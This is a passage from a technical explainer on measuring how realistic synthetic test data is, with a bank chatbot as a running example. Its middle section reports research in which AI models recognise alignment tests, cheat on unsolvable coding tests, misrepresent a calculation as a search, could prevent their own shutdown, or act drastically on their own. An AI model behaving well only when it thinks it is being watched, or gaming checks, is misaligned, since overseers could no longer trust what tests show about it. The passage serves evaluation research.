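An experiment with pairs of small language models tested whether the differences mattered. In each pair, one model was trained on prompts from an earlier period or from another group or place. The other was trained on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, but not on the test prompts themselves. GPT-4o then judged which model answered better.

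| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper summarises this as a 73% average loss in performance. This figure is the average of the three loss rates, not a fall in accuracy, and a model can lose most comparisons with answers that are only slightly worse.

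The size of the drift also doesn't predict the size of the loss. Prompts differed less between user groups than over time, yet the loss rate between user groups was about twice as high. This is probably partly because the models compared over time had overlapping training data. For example, one model was trained on months 0 to 3 and the other on months 0 to 7, so about half of the second model's data came from the same four months. The models for user groups and places had no such overlap.

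Geography may also explain less of the difference between places than it seems to. Seegmiller and Preum print two example prompts from Pennsylvania, and both are requests for scripts about American college sports, possibly from the same person. If a few heavy users write most of a place's prompts, those prompts reflect their habits. The researchers noticed that frequent users often repeat templates, so a rival model trained on the same group might also have had near copies of the test prompts in its training data. Language may also contribute to the differences, since one example from Paris is in French even though the researchers kept only conversations that a program had classified as English.

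These results show that a model does better if it is trained on the right users' prompts, but not that one finished model does worse for some users than for others. They also largely leave out attacks, because the researchers used a version of WildChat with toxic conversations removed.

Still, drops in MAUVE from 0.96 to 0.54 or 0.05 are large enough to matter for a filter whose reference sample comes from a single period or place. But changes in users' prompts between releases mattered less in OpenAI's forecasts. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Their data came from a very large and varied service, where one group's habits have less influence than at the bank. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's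 deployment than between models, and suspect they should have used more recent conversations.

### Correcting a synthetic estimate with real cases

A small set of carefully checked real cases can correct an estimate based on a much larger and cheaper set. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. In the version that Stanford AIMS Lab describes, a language model judges all N answers and people also judge n of them:

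estimate = (1/N) Σ Ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

Ŷᵢ is 1 if the language model labels answer i a failure, and Yᵢ is 1 if people do. The first sum covers all N answers. The second covers the n answers that people judged and measures the language model's average error.

Suppose the language model labels 8% of the chatbot's answers to 10,000 real messages as failures. People check a random sample of 200 of these answers and find 20 failures (10%), while the language model labeled only 14 of the same 200 (7%) as failures. Adding the difference of 3 percentage points to the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

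The method also makes the estimate more precise. Its variance is

σ²(Ŷ)/N + σ²(Y − Ŷ)/n

so the few human judgements add little uncertainty if the language model usually agrees with them. If it missed eight failures among the 200 and raised two false alarms, the 95% interval is 11% plus or minus 3.1 points. The 200 human judgements alone would give 10% plus or minus 4.2.

This method corrects errors in automatic judgements of real messages, but it doesn't correct for messages being artificial. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that the method assumes the large set of inputs follows the same distribution as the small one. That assumption fails if a generator wrote the large set.

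Simply adjusting the generated failure rate by its difference from the real one doesn't help. If the chatbot fails on 6% of 10,000 generated messages and 10% of 200 real ones, the generated rate is 4 points too low. Adding 4 points gives 10%, the rate already measured on the real messages, so the generated tests contribute nothing to the estimate.

Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, get around this by generating each synthetic text from one particular real text. For a simple average, the idea works roughly like this:

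estimate = Ȳₙ + λ (Z̄_N − Z̄ₙ)

Ȳₙ is the failure rate on the n real messages that people have checked. Z̄ₙ is the failure rate on the synthetic versions of those messages, and Z̄_N is the rate on the synthetic versions of all N real messages, most of which nobody has checked. The weight λ depends on how well a failure on the synthetic version predicts a failure on the original.

Suppose the chatbot fails on 10% of the bank's 200 checked messages, 7% of their synthetic versions, and 9% of the synthetic versions of all 5,000 real messages. The 200 checked messages were apparently slightly easier than average, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate rises from 10% to 11%. The synthetic messages can be consistently too easy or too hard without biasing the result, because that error affects both Z̄_N and Z̄_n and cancels out.

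If the synthetic versions predict nothing, the best λ is 0 and the bank uses only its 200 real results. Byun and colleagues prove that useless synthetic data does no harm in very large samples. But the bank has to estimate λ from only 200 checked messages, so it may lose some precision.

Both corrections need real messages that represent the deployment. If all the bank's real messages come from the English-speaking branch, the corrected estimate applies only to that branch, and its narrow interval would make the bank overconfident about everyone else. If the bank has 200 checked messages and none is an attack, it can't use the correction to estimate how the chatbot handles attacks. The bank could apply the method separately to its 40 recorded attempts at misuse, but the interval would be wide, and the result would apply only to attackers who behave like those 40.

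## Alignment tests screened for realism

Alignment tests check whether a model would do something its developers don't want, such as sabotage work or deceive a user. Whether the model can tell that an input is artificial matters much more here than in most of the tests described so far, because a model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only during the test. Embedding distance doesn't show whether the tested model will notice, so some researchers instead have a language model read the test and judge whether it looks like real use.

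Evaluation awareness could make test results much too favourable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly but mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.1% of tests and 9.5% of real conversations.

Researchers can measure a model's evaluation awareness by looking for signs of suspicion in what it writes, or by showing it a conversation and asking whether it was a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the first measure as a lower bound, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. It treats the second as closer to an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Training can raise both. According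 to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some alignment training of OpenAI's model o3 at least doubled its evaluation awareness.

### The classifier two-sample test

Statisticians have a similar method, the classifier two-sample test. The bank could apply it to 200 generated and 200 real messages:

1. Mix the messages and set half of them aside.
2. Train a classifier on the other half to tell generated messages from real ones.
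3. Count how many of the 200 unseen messages it labels correctly.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and it will label about 100 of 200 unseen messages correctly. It would label 113 or more correctly by chance less than 5% of the time, so an accuracy of 56.5% is evidence of a difference. With only 40 unseen messages, it would need 26 correct labels, or 65%, to meet the same threshold.

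On two equally large sets, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

½ + ¼ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of input x in real and generated messages. In the bank's first batch, every generated message was about card delivery, compared with 40% of the real ones. A classifier that labels all card-delivery messages as generated and all others as real gets every generated message right and 60% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 80%. The test therefore catches a batch that lacks variety even if each message is convincing.

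A classifier that can't beat chance is evidence that the two sets are similar, but a better classifier or more data might still separate them. The evidence is weaker when a language model does the judging, because researchers usually skip step 2. The model relies on its own idea of what a test looks like, and if it sees one message at a time, it can't detect that too many of them are about cards. It can also score well below 50% by consistently mistaking generated items for real ones. That is also evidence of a difference, since reversing its answers would beat chance.

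### Petri's realism filter

Petri is an open-source tool for running alignment tests. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model called the auditor receives a short description of a scenario and simulates everything around the tested model, including the user's messages and the output of any tools. A third model scores the finished conversation for misbehaviour.

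Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a filter that checks the auditor's work at every turn. Meridian Labs, which publishes documentation for the tool, describes how it works:

1. The auditor prepares a message, a tool result or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).
2. Another model scores its realism from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0.6, the tested model receives the content. If it is lower, the auditor gets an explanation of what gave the test away and tries again.

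If the scoring fails, for example because the program can't read the score, the filter lets the content through. Testers can change the threshold of 0.6. To control how many real steps the filter would reject, they can instead use a percentile threshold based on steps from real conversations.

Anthropic tried the filter on ten models. With it, Claude models said they suspected a test less often, by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the scenario descriptions by hand reduced the rate by 21.7%, and doing both reduced it by 47.3%. If the two methods worked independently, the combined drop would be about 51%, so they seem to fix mostly different problems. Anthropic developed both by checking how often models mentioned a test, and says it has no concrete evidence yet of how much they reduce unspoken awareness.

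A threshold for each step can also let small clues accumulate. Suppose every step is 1.2 times as likely in a test as in real use, a difference few filters would catch. If the clues are independent, a conversation of 30 such steps is 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times as likely in a test as in real use. A filter needs to score the whole conversation so far to detect this.

The filter sometimes made tests less informative. Many scenarios contain a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. The realism measures moved honeypots later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material, and several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic's researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. A tester who saw only the lower rate of drastic actions might conclude that the models were safer.

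### Win rates against real conversations

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) show a judge one simulated and one real conversation and ask which is more realistic, instead of using single scores. They repeat this with 25 or 30 real conversations and compute the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge chose the simulated one. A win rate of 50% would mean that the judge finds the two equally realistic.

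The researchers prefer to have a judge compare conversations in pairs, because a judge may suspect every conversation of being a test. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated single conversations from 0 to 10, it confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, whereas win rates from the paired comparisons varied more smoothly.

The main experiment covered five scenarios in which a user asks the model to fix a program so that it passes a software test, and forbids it to change the test. No fix can satisfy the test, so the model may cheat. With standard Petri, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and program files. This also worked better than the realism filter, probably in part because the auditor has to invent another set of files when the filter rejects an implausible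 one. When the auditor had real files to copy, the judge was much less likely to call a conversation "too clean".

Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the others, so there was no sign that unrealistic tests had hidden much misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues caution that results may differ for other models and tasks.

The result of a win-rate test depends on the real conversations used for comparison. Sonnet 4.5 often judged real but harmful conversations less realistic than ordinary ones, so the usual target of 50% is too high for harmful tests. Suppose real attempts to misuse the bank's chatbot win only 20% of their comparisons with ordinary messages. Simulated attempts that also won 20% would then be as convincing as real ones, and a filter that required 40% would reject most real attempts. The bank should instead compare simulated attempts with its 40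 recorded ones, if it has enough of each kind.

Kissane and colleagues partly did this by adding harmful chats, and chats with people in unusual or vulnerable situations, to one of their comparison sets. Even so, a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown had a win rate near zero, and adding real resources didn't raise it. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the resources raised it only to 19.3%.

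### One rewritten message among three real ones

Kissane and colleagues also tried hiding one simulated conversation among many real ones and asking the judge to find it. They dropped the method partly because the judge could identify the simulated conversation without recognising it as a test. For example, it mentioned that this conversation was much longer than the others.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller group. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering people or pretending to be human. Of its 969 opening messages, 322 come directly from WildChat, the public collection of chats. The other 647 are real messages that a language model rewrote to make chatbots more likely to encourage such attachment.

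Each rewrite had to pass a naturalness filter. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked it together with three real messages by how likely a person was to have written each one, and the rewrite failed if it came last. A genuine message would come last about a quarter of the time, so this rule wrongly rejects 25% of perfectly natural messages and would pass 75% of them. The rewrites passed far less often:

| Model that wrote the rewrite | Share that passed |
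|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8% |

The judge was therefore good at picking out rewrites, and it was harshest on its own rewrites. This is some evidence against a judge favouring text from its own model family. It may have recognised its own style, or its rewrites may have been less natural than the others.

Seven people then each tried to pick the real message in ten pairs. They were right in 20 of 70 answers for rewrites that had passed the filter, and in 25 of 70 for rewrites that had failed it. Huang and colleagues conclude that people can't tell rewrites from real messages. But guessing would give about 35 correct answers, and 20 is too few to be chance if the answers were independent. The people seem to have consistently mistaken the rewrites for the real messages, which suggests that the two differ in some way that people misread. However,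 they may all have seen the same ten pairs, in which case a few odd pairs could explain much of the result.

The filter also didn't keep the mix of topics. Small talk made up 47.8% of the real messages, while personal development made up 45.7% of the rewrites. Most models ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.92 between their scores, but some comparisons changed. GPT-4o broke the benchmark's rules slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.6 on real messages (34.8% against 36.8%) but much more often on the natural-looking rewrites (42.2% against 28.1%). Huang and colleagues attribute such shifts mainly to rewrites that encourage a model to hide that it is an AI, which GPT models do more often than Claude models.

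### Criticism and revision

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested whether more computation can make Petri's simulations more realistic. In their main method, critique refinement, a copy of the tested model helps the auditor:

1. The auditor writes four versions of its next step.
2. The copy criticises each version and explains how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor rewrites it.
3. The copy compares the old and new versions and keeps the more realistic one. Steps 2 and 3 happen twice.
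4. The four survivors meet in a knockout, with the copy choosing the winner of each pair.

This procedure revises every step, whereas Petri's filter triggers a revision only below a threshold. The researchers ran it on 149 scenarios. For coding, they also built DISH, which runs the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its messages, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine. They tried DISH on 12 scenarios and 12 rewordings of them. They calculated win rates by comparing the simulations with 20 chats from WildChat and 20 real Claude Code sessions.

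| Tested model | Standard Petri | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding only | With DISH, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every win rate stayed far below 50%. In the coding tests, DISH did better than Petri's realism filter or giving the auditor real resources, although only its gains over standard Petri on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. On GPT-5.5, the win rate was at most 1% with either the filter or the resources, and 9% with DISH and critique refinement combined.

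The experiments also help explain why filtering has a limited effect. On Sonnet 4.6, choosing the best of up to eight candidates without criticising them barely raised the win rate, while sixteen rounds of criticism and revision on a single candidate raised it from 9% to 34%. Filtering is limited to the candidates the auditor writes, whereas criticism can identify a specific flaw, and each revision builds on the last. How the judge expressed its preference mattered less, with win rates after four rounds ranging from 29% to 37% under three scoring rules.

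The researchers also checked whether the money would be better spent on longer tests. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try different continuations. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic continuation had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same comparisons. They chose the continuation using one set of real conversations and scored it using another. Using the same set for both would have inflated the win rate from 18% to 26%.

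More realistic tests sometimes strayed from their purpose. Separate models scored how closely each test followed its scenario, and for GPT-5.5 the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. It fell because GPT-5.5's criticism mentioned the scenario's goal in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Criticism that addresses only realism can make a test more realistic by removing what it was meant to test. Win rates still improved in the scenarios where the tests had kept to their purpose.

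Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 misbehaved more in the realistic tests than in the standard ones, while GPT-5.5 misbehaved less. Because the tests themselves had changed, the increase does not show that evaluation awareness had been hiding misbehaviour. The realistic tests replaced blunt harmful requests with gradual, plausible ones, which Sonnet 4.6 was more willing to follow. In the standard tests, GPT-5.5 had misbehaved mostly by taking drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The realistic tests no longer created that situation.

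### When the judge shares the blind spots

In critique refinement, the model that guides the revisions also computes the final win rate, so the gains could partly come from satisfying that one judge, as with the image generators that used the same VAE for search and scoring. Models from other families help check this by rating the suspicion expressed in the conversations, which also fell. With DISH on Opus 4.7, the average suspicion score dropped from 0.31 to 0.01 after the researchers added critique refinement, though this score doesn't capture suspicion that a model leaves unstated.

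It makes sense to use the tested model as the judge because the tester wants to avoid making that model suspicious. But this also gives the model influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of a model using this influence to weaken a test, but they didn't investigate the risk.

A high win rate doesn't always mean that simulated conversations closely match real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker judge, already picked simulated conversations over real ones 66% of the time, and revision with an earlier version of the method raised this to 83%. The increase is an improvement if the aim is to make Haiku less likely to identify a test, but it moves the win rate further from the 50% that indistinguishable sets would produce in a two-sample test.

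Kissane and colleagues found that judges differed greatly in their ability to detect tests. Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 gave very different win rates for the same conversations, but these rates changed little depending on which of the two models had written the replies being tested. This suggests that the judges weren't simply favouring their own replies, but a test for favouritism can't detect mistakes that the auditor and judge share. If both have the same wrong idea of how bank customers complain, the judge will approve the auditor's mistakes. A judge from another model family may catch some of these errors, and a classifier trained on real complaints could catch errors that both families make.

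### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two kinds of cues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some are in the environment, such as a tool result that looks invented, and others are in the task, such as an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Testers can often remove the environmental cues, but the task cues may be essential to the test.

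They built a more realistic set of instructions and tools for Petri by studying how Claude Code works. To test the environment alone, they took real Claude Code sessions from their institute, had a language model summarise what each user wanted, and ran the same tasks in simulation. When shown a real and a simulated session, most models could not pick out the simulated one more often than chance. The most accurate, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 judged the new environment less test-like than standard Petri in 74% of comparisons.

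The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise as tests, and the models often pointed to the unusually high stakes. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test unprompted in 26.5% of cases without a separate reasoning step and 36.3% with one, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 preview. None of the four models sabotaged the research, though two often refused to help with it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage work only when it is confident it won't be caught.

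They argue that suspicion caused by a task doesn't necessarily invalidate a test, because the same task would make the model just as suspicious in real use, and the test would still predict its behaviour. This is a good argument for tasks that people already give to models, such as some harmful requests in public chats, but it is less convincing for tasks that don't yet occur. If those tasks later become routine, they may stop seeming suspicious, and models could behave differently.

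The near-chance results for ordinary tasks may also be out of date. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding tasks and compared each simulation with the original session. Even the best single method had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Comparing sessions about the same task may make a simulation's remaining flaws easier to see, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, a tester who finds that one model can't recognise a simulated environment should repeat the check for its successor.

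### Replayed conversations

A tester can avoid many of these clues by reusing real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulated deployments, where only the last reply was new. To check for evaluation awareness, they had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify whole conversations as tests or real use. They also used other models to search the tested model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would supervise or grade it.

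Williams and colleagues report that all three rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The last column shows the highest rates consistent with that factor.

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real use | Simulated deployment, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 14% |
| Model mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | 0.05% |
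| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% | 0.3% |

Used as a two-sample test on equal numbers of conversations, the detector would distinguish traditional tests from real use with about 97% accuracy, and simulated deployments from real use with at most about 54%. Much of its success came from obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of its false alarms on real use were understandable, because people do test a chatbot's abilities or ask for help with schoolwork.

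The close match isn't surprising, since everything except the last reply was real and GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversations might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

Predictions of behaviour after release were useful but uneven. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all the kinds studied. Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the simulations' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and last year's rates would probably correlate strongly too. The simulations would also have revealed a new kind of cheating before release, in which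 GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4, however, they underestimated the rate of this behaviour by the factor of 21 mentioned earlier.

Outside researchers can replay public chats instead of OpenAI's conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions were right about which would misbehave less.

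Replaying is harder when a model uses tools, because a new model may run a different command and need a result that nobody recorded. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results for coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged which of two continuations was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no extra information. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original session, the program files as they were at the time, records of similar tool results and read-only access to network services. The researchers had improved both the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, which makes the result more convincing than one from an untuned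 judge. But the simulator and judge were the same model, so they may have overlooked the same mistakes.

The main remaining weakness of replaying old conversations is that it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Testers can replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then reduce their weight in the results, as with the importance weights used earlier for the bank's messages. This doesn't help if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, because no old conversation will contain a request to do them.

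## Defects that similarity scores do not register

Similarity scores can miss defects in the tests they measure. Researchers can check for this directly by creating data with a known defect and seeing whether the score changes. Räisä and colleagues did this with twelve metrics, six for fidelity and six for diversity.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

The best-known of these metrics rely on nearest neighbours. The program centres a ball on each reference item and makes it just large enough to reach that item's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. The balls are therefore smaller where reference items are closer together.

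- Precision is the share of generated items that lie inside at least one ball.
- Density counts how many balls each generated item lies in, averages the counts and divides by k.
- Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated item.
- Recall reverses the roles. The program draws balls around the generated items, and recall is the share of reference items that lie inside at least one of them.

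Precision and density measure fidelity, while coverage and recall measure diversity.

With k = 1 and the reference {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, every ball has a radius of 1. The collapsed set {3, 3, 3, 3, 3} has a precision of 1. Its recall is 0.2, because balls around identical items have a radius of 0 and contain only the 3. Its coverage is 0.6, because the balls around 2, 3 and 4 contain 3. The shifted set {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} scores 1 on all three measures, because the shift is no larger than the gap between neighbours.

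Outliers in the reference sample can inflate precision. If the sample also contains a 20, its nearest neighbour is the 5, so its ball runs from 5 to 35, and precision counts a generated 12 or 30 as realistic. Density reduces this problem. With k = 5, an item that lies only in the outlier's ball adds 1/5 to the total, while a typical item lies in about five balls and adds about 1. But density has no upper limit, and in some of Räisä and colleagues' experiments it reached about 200, although a perfect generator would have scored about 1.

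### Fifteen planted defects

Räisä and colleagues ran 15 checks, most of them with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points from simple distributions. They moved the average, changed the spread, added an outlier, dropped or invented groups, and rounded numbers. The checks had 30 pass-or-fail criteria in total. Some required a score to move in the right direction, and others required it to come within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in an extreme case. Their results give these totals:

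| Pair of metrics | Fidelity metric, passes out of 30 | Diversity metric, passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 |
| α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

The metrics passed 38% of the checks overall. The criteria are strict, and a metric that works in 1 and 8 dimensions but not in 64 fails the whole criterion, so this result doesn't mean the metrics would miss 62% of real faults. The researchers accept that an imperfect metric can be useful and that some checks won't matter to some users. Two of the three researchers had helped to create α-precision and β-recall, so their criticism includes their own work.

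All twelve metrics responded correctly when the generator's average simply moved, but all failed when the generated points differed from the real ones by six standard deviations in one dimension and matched them in up to 1,000 others. The two sets barely overlapped, so the right score was close to 0. However, the average squared distance between two random points in 1,001 dimensions is 2,002, and the shift adds only 36, so the typical distance grows from 44.7 to 45.1, less than 1%. α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing, probably because they use a learned embedding that can emphasize the dimension that differs.

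All twelve metrics also failed to distinguish exact numbers from rounded ones, though mostly when the rounding was very fine. In another check, the real and generated points filled two cubes that shared 20% of their volume. The correct score was 0.2, and no metric came close. In 64 dimensions, such cubes are offset by only 2.5% of their width along each axis, so the 80% of generated points outside the real cube are at most 0.2 cube widths from it. Two random points in the cube are about 3.3 widths apart.

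Räisä and colleagues conclude that these metrics can help rank generators but can't show whether a generator is good. That is a problem for a filter, which has to accept or reject. For example, in several checks with 64 dimensions, the best possible α-precision score was about 0.5, which would indicate bad data in fewer dimensions. A real-to-real baseline partly solves this, but it doesn't help if the defect barely changes the metric.

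Testers still use these scores. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) measures the fidelity of synthetic tables with a version of α-precision based on distance from the centre of the normalised real data. This version apparently omits the learned embedding, the feature that brought α-precision closest to detecting the one-dimensional defect.

Alaa and colleagues had earlier planted a defect in a set of generated pictures of handwritten digits. They started with 1,000 pictures of each digit and replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. β-recall fell steadily, but standard recall stayed the same until no other digits were left, because a few pictures of a digit are enough to cover it. With 90% replaced, about 9,100 of the 10,000 pictures would be zeros and standard recall would still be unchanged.

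### A few broken tests in a large batch

Suppose 5 of 500 generated tests are broken, perhaps because the text stops in the middle of a sentence, and each lies a distance of 1 from the intact test it should have been. Turning the intact batch into the broken one means moving 5/500 of the earth by 1, at a cost of 0.01. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the distance to the reference sample can rise by at most 0.01. In general, if a share e of the batch is bad,

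W(batch with bad items, Y) ≤ W(intact batch, Y) + e × D

where Y is the reference sample and D is the average distance between the bad items and the intact ones they replace. If all embeddings have length 1, no two are more than 2 apart, so five broken tests can't add more than 0.02 however bad they are. Maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel has a similar limit of about 1.4 × e, or 0.014.

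Such a small rise is within the ordinary variation between batches. If real-to-real distances at this batch size average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95th percentile is about 0.616. An average batch with five broken tests would reach at most 0.61 and pass.

Five broken tests in a set of 500 can double the reported failure rate. If a bank's chatbot fails 5 of the 495 intact tests and the bank also counts the five broken ones as failures, it reports 2% instead of 1%. A similarity threshold applied to each test will catch broken tests that are far from the reference sample, but not those close to it. A random check of 50 tests has a 59% chance of missing all five. Reading the ten recorded failures takes less time and would reveal every broken test.

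Alaa and colleagues tested item-level removal on synthetic records of Brazilian COVID patients. They discarded records that looked atypical or copied, and trained a model on the rest to predict which patients would die. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the first a higher risk 78% of the time, compared with 76% when it was trained on the unfiltered records. This small gain didn't require any change to the generator.

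### Copies of the reference sample

Copies of the bank's own messages score almost perfectly but test nothing new. The bank could detect wholesale copying by setting a minimum distance as well as a maximum, because two separate batches of real messages are never as close as a batch and its copy. This would miss a handful of copies, which change the distance as little as a handful of broken tests does.

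Alaa and colleagues report that the winning entry in a 2020 competition to generate intensive-care data just added random noise to the real records. It scored well on precision and recall but was among the worst entries on authenticity, their measure of copying. A generated item y counts as a copy if it is at least as close to its nearest reference item x as x is to any other reference item. Authenticity is the share of generated items that don't count as copies.

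The rule can flag many items even when none are copies. If one number in a large set of randomly scattered real numbers is treated as generated, the rule flags it whenever it and its closest neighbour are nearest to each other. This happens if the gap between them is the smallest of three gaps in a row, which has a probability of 1/3 on each side, or 2/3 altogether. For points scattered on a plane, the probability is about 62%, and it tends to fall further with more dimensions. Alaa and colleagues interpret an authenticity of 0.4 as meaning that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, but entirely fresh data could score about as low. A tester should therefore also compute the score for unused real items.

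The rule also flags too many tests that resemble rare messages. The bank's stolen-card report, written half in Spanish, has no close neighbours in the reference sample, so the rule would flag almost any generated message similar to it, even one about a different theft.

Other checks for copying include a baseline. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) splits the real data in two and measures the distance from each record in one half to its nearest neighbour in the other. It then counts the generated records that are closer to a real one than, say, the 5th percentile of those distances, and divides by the number expected by chance. With 500 messages in each half and 500 generated ones, about 25 would fall below that limit by chance, so a count of 80 would give a score of 3.2. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021)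 compares each generated record's distance to the training data with its distance to an equally large set held out from training. If the generator isn't copying, about half the records should be closer to the training data. The paper also warns against deleting exact matches, because a record's absence from a large synthetic set can reveal that it was in the real one.

Chapelle and Falissard (2023), in *Statistical properties and privacy guarantees of an original distance-based fully synthetic data generation method*, turned essentially the same rule as authenticity into a filter. They generated records from interviews with 600 French prisoners, deleted those too close to a real prisoner and generated replacements until they had enough. Their risk score for how well someone could infer the severity of a prisoner's mental illness from other facts fell from 0.183 to 0.164. The records also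 became slightly easier to distinguish from real ones. The score for this rose from 0.109 to 0.123, where 0 means a classifier can't separate them at all and 0.25 means it separates them perfectly.

The filter also tended to keep records with an interview length of zero minutes, an error in the original data. Chapelle and Falissard suggest that this value made the records so different from others that they passed easily. A filter that only rejects items for being too similar to others therefore favours broken items, so testers also need to check for implausible values.

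Copy checks also miss subtler traces of the original data. Yao, Krčo and colleagues tested three generators on three collections of personal records in *The DCR Delusion* (2025). In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed a copy check with a 5th-percentile limit based on unused real data. The researchers also trained an attack to infer whether a generator had seen a given record. For some records, the attack correctly ranked a dataset made with the record against one made without it at least 80% of the time. These records were chosen because they were unusual, but a further test on one generator and one collection found some leakage for 20% of all records. For the bank, passing a copy check rules out near-duplicates but doesn't show that the tests are independent of the messages the generator saw.

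### A changed "not" or number

A customer who writes "I did not make this payment of 40 pounds yesterday" needs a fraud investigation. Without the "not", the same sentence might come from someone who wants a receipt. An embedding that only counts words gives the two sentences a cosine similarity of 0.95. Dropping one word from a message of 50 different words leaves a similarity of 0.99. A neural embedding may give more weight to "not", depending on its training, but it has the same difficulty as the metrics in the one-dimension check, because many matching features can hide one decisive difference.

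Golsefid's set of rewritten mathematics problems separates the amount of change from its meaning. The program measures the amount by comparing sequences of characters, and on that measure deleting "not" from the payment sentence changes about 4% of the text. Separate gates check the meaning:

1. A structural gate checks that the quantities needed for the answer are still there, so a 40 that has become 400 fails.
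2. For four kinds of rewriting, a language model decides whether the new text entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. Only entailment passes.
3. A language model also judges whether a paraphrase or misspelled version keeps the content and answer, and whether added sentences are really irrelevant or inessential.

Rewrites that change only the layout skip the meaning checks because every word stays in place. Golsefid recommends comparing the gates' decisions with human judgements but didn't make that comparison, so it isn't clear how many bad tests passed or good ones failed. If the models that wrote and judged the problems misread the same sentence, the gates will let the error through.

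### Wrong expected answers

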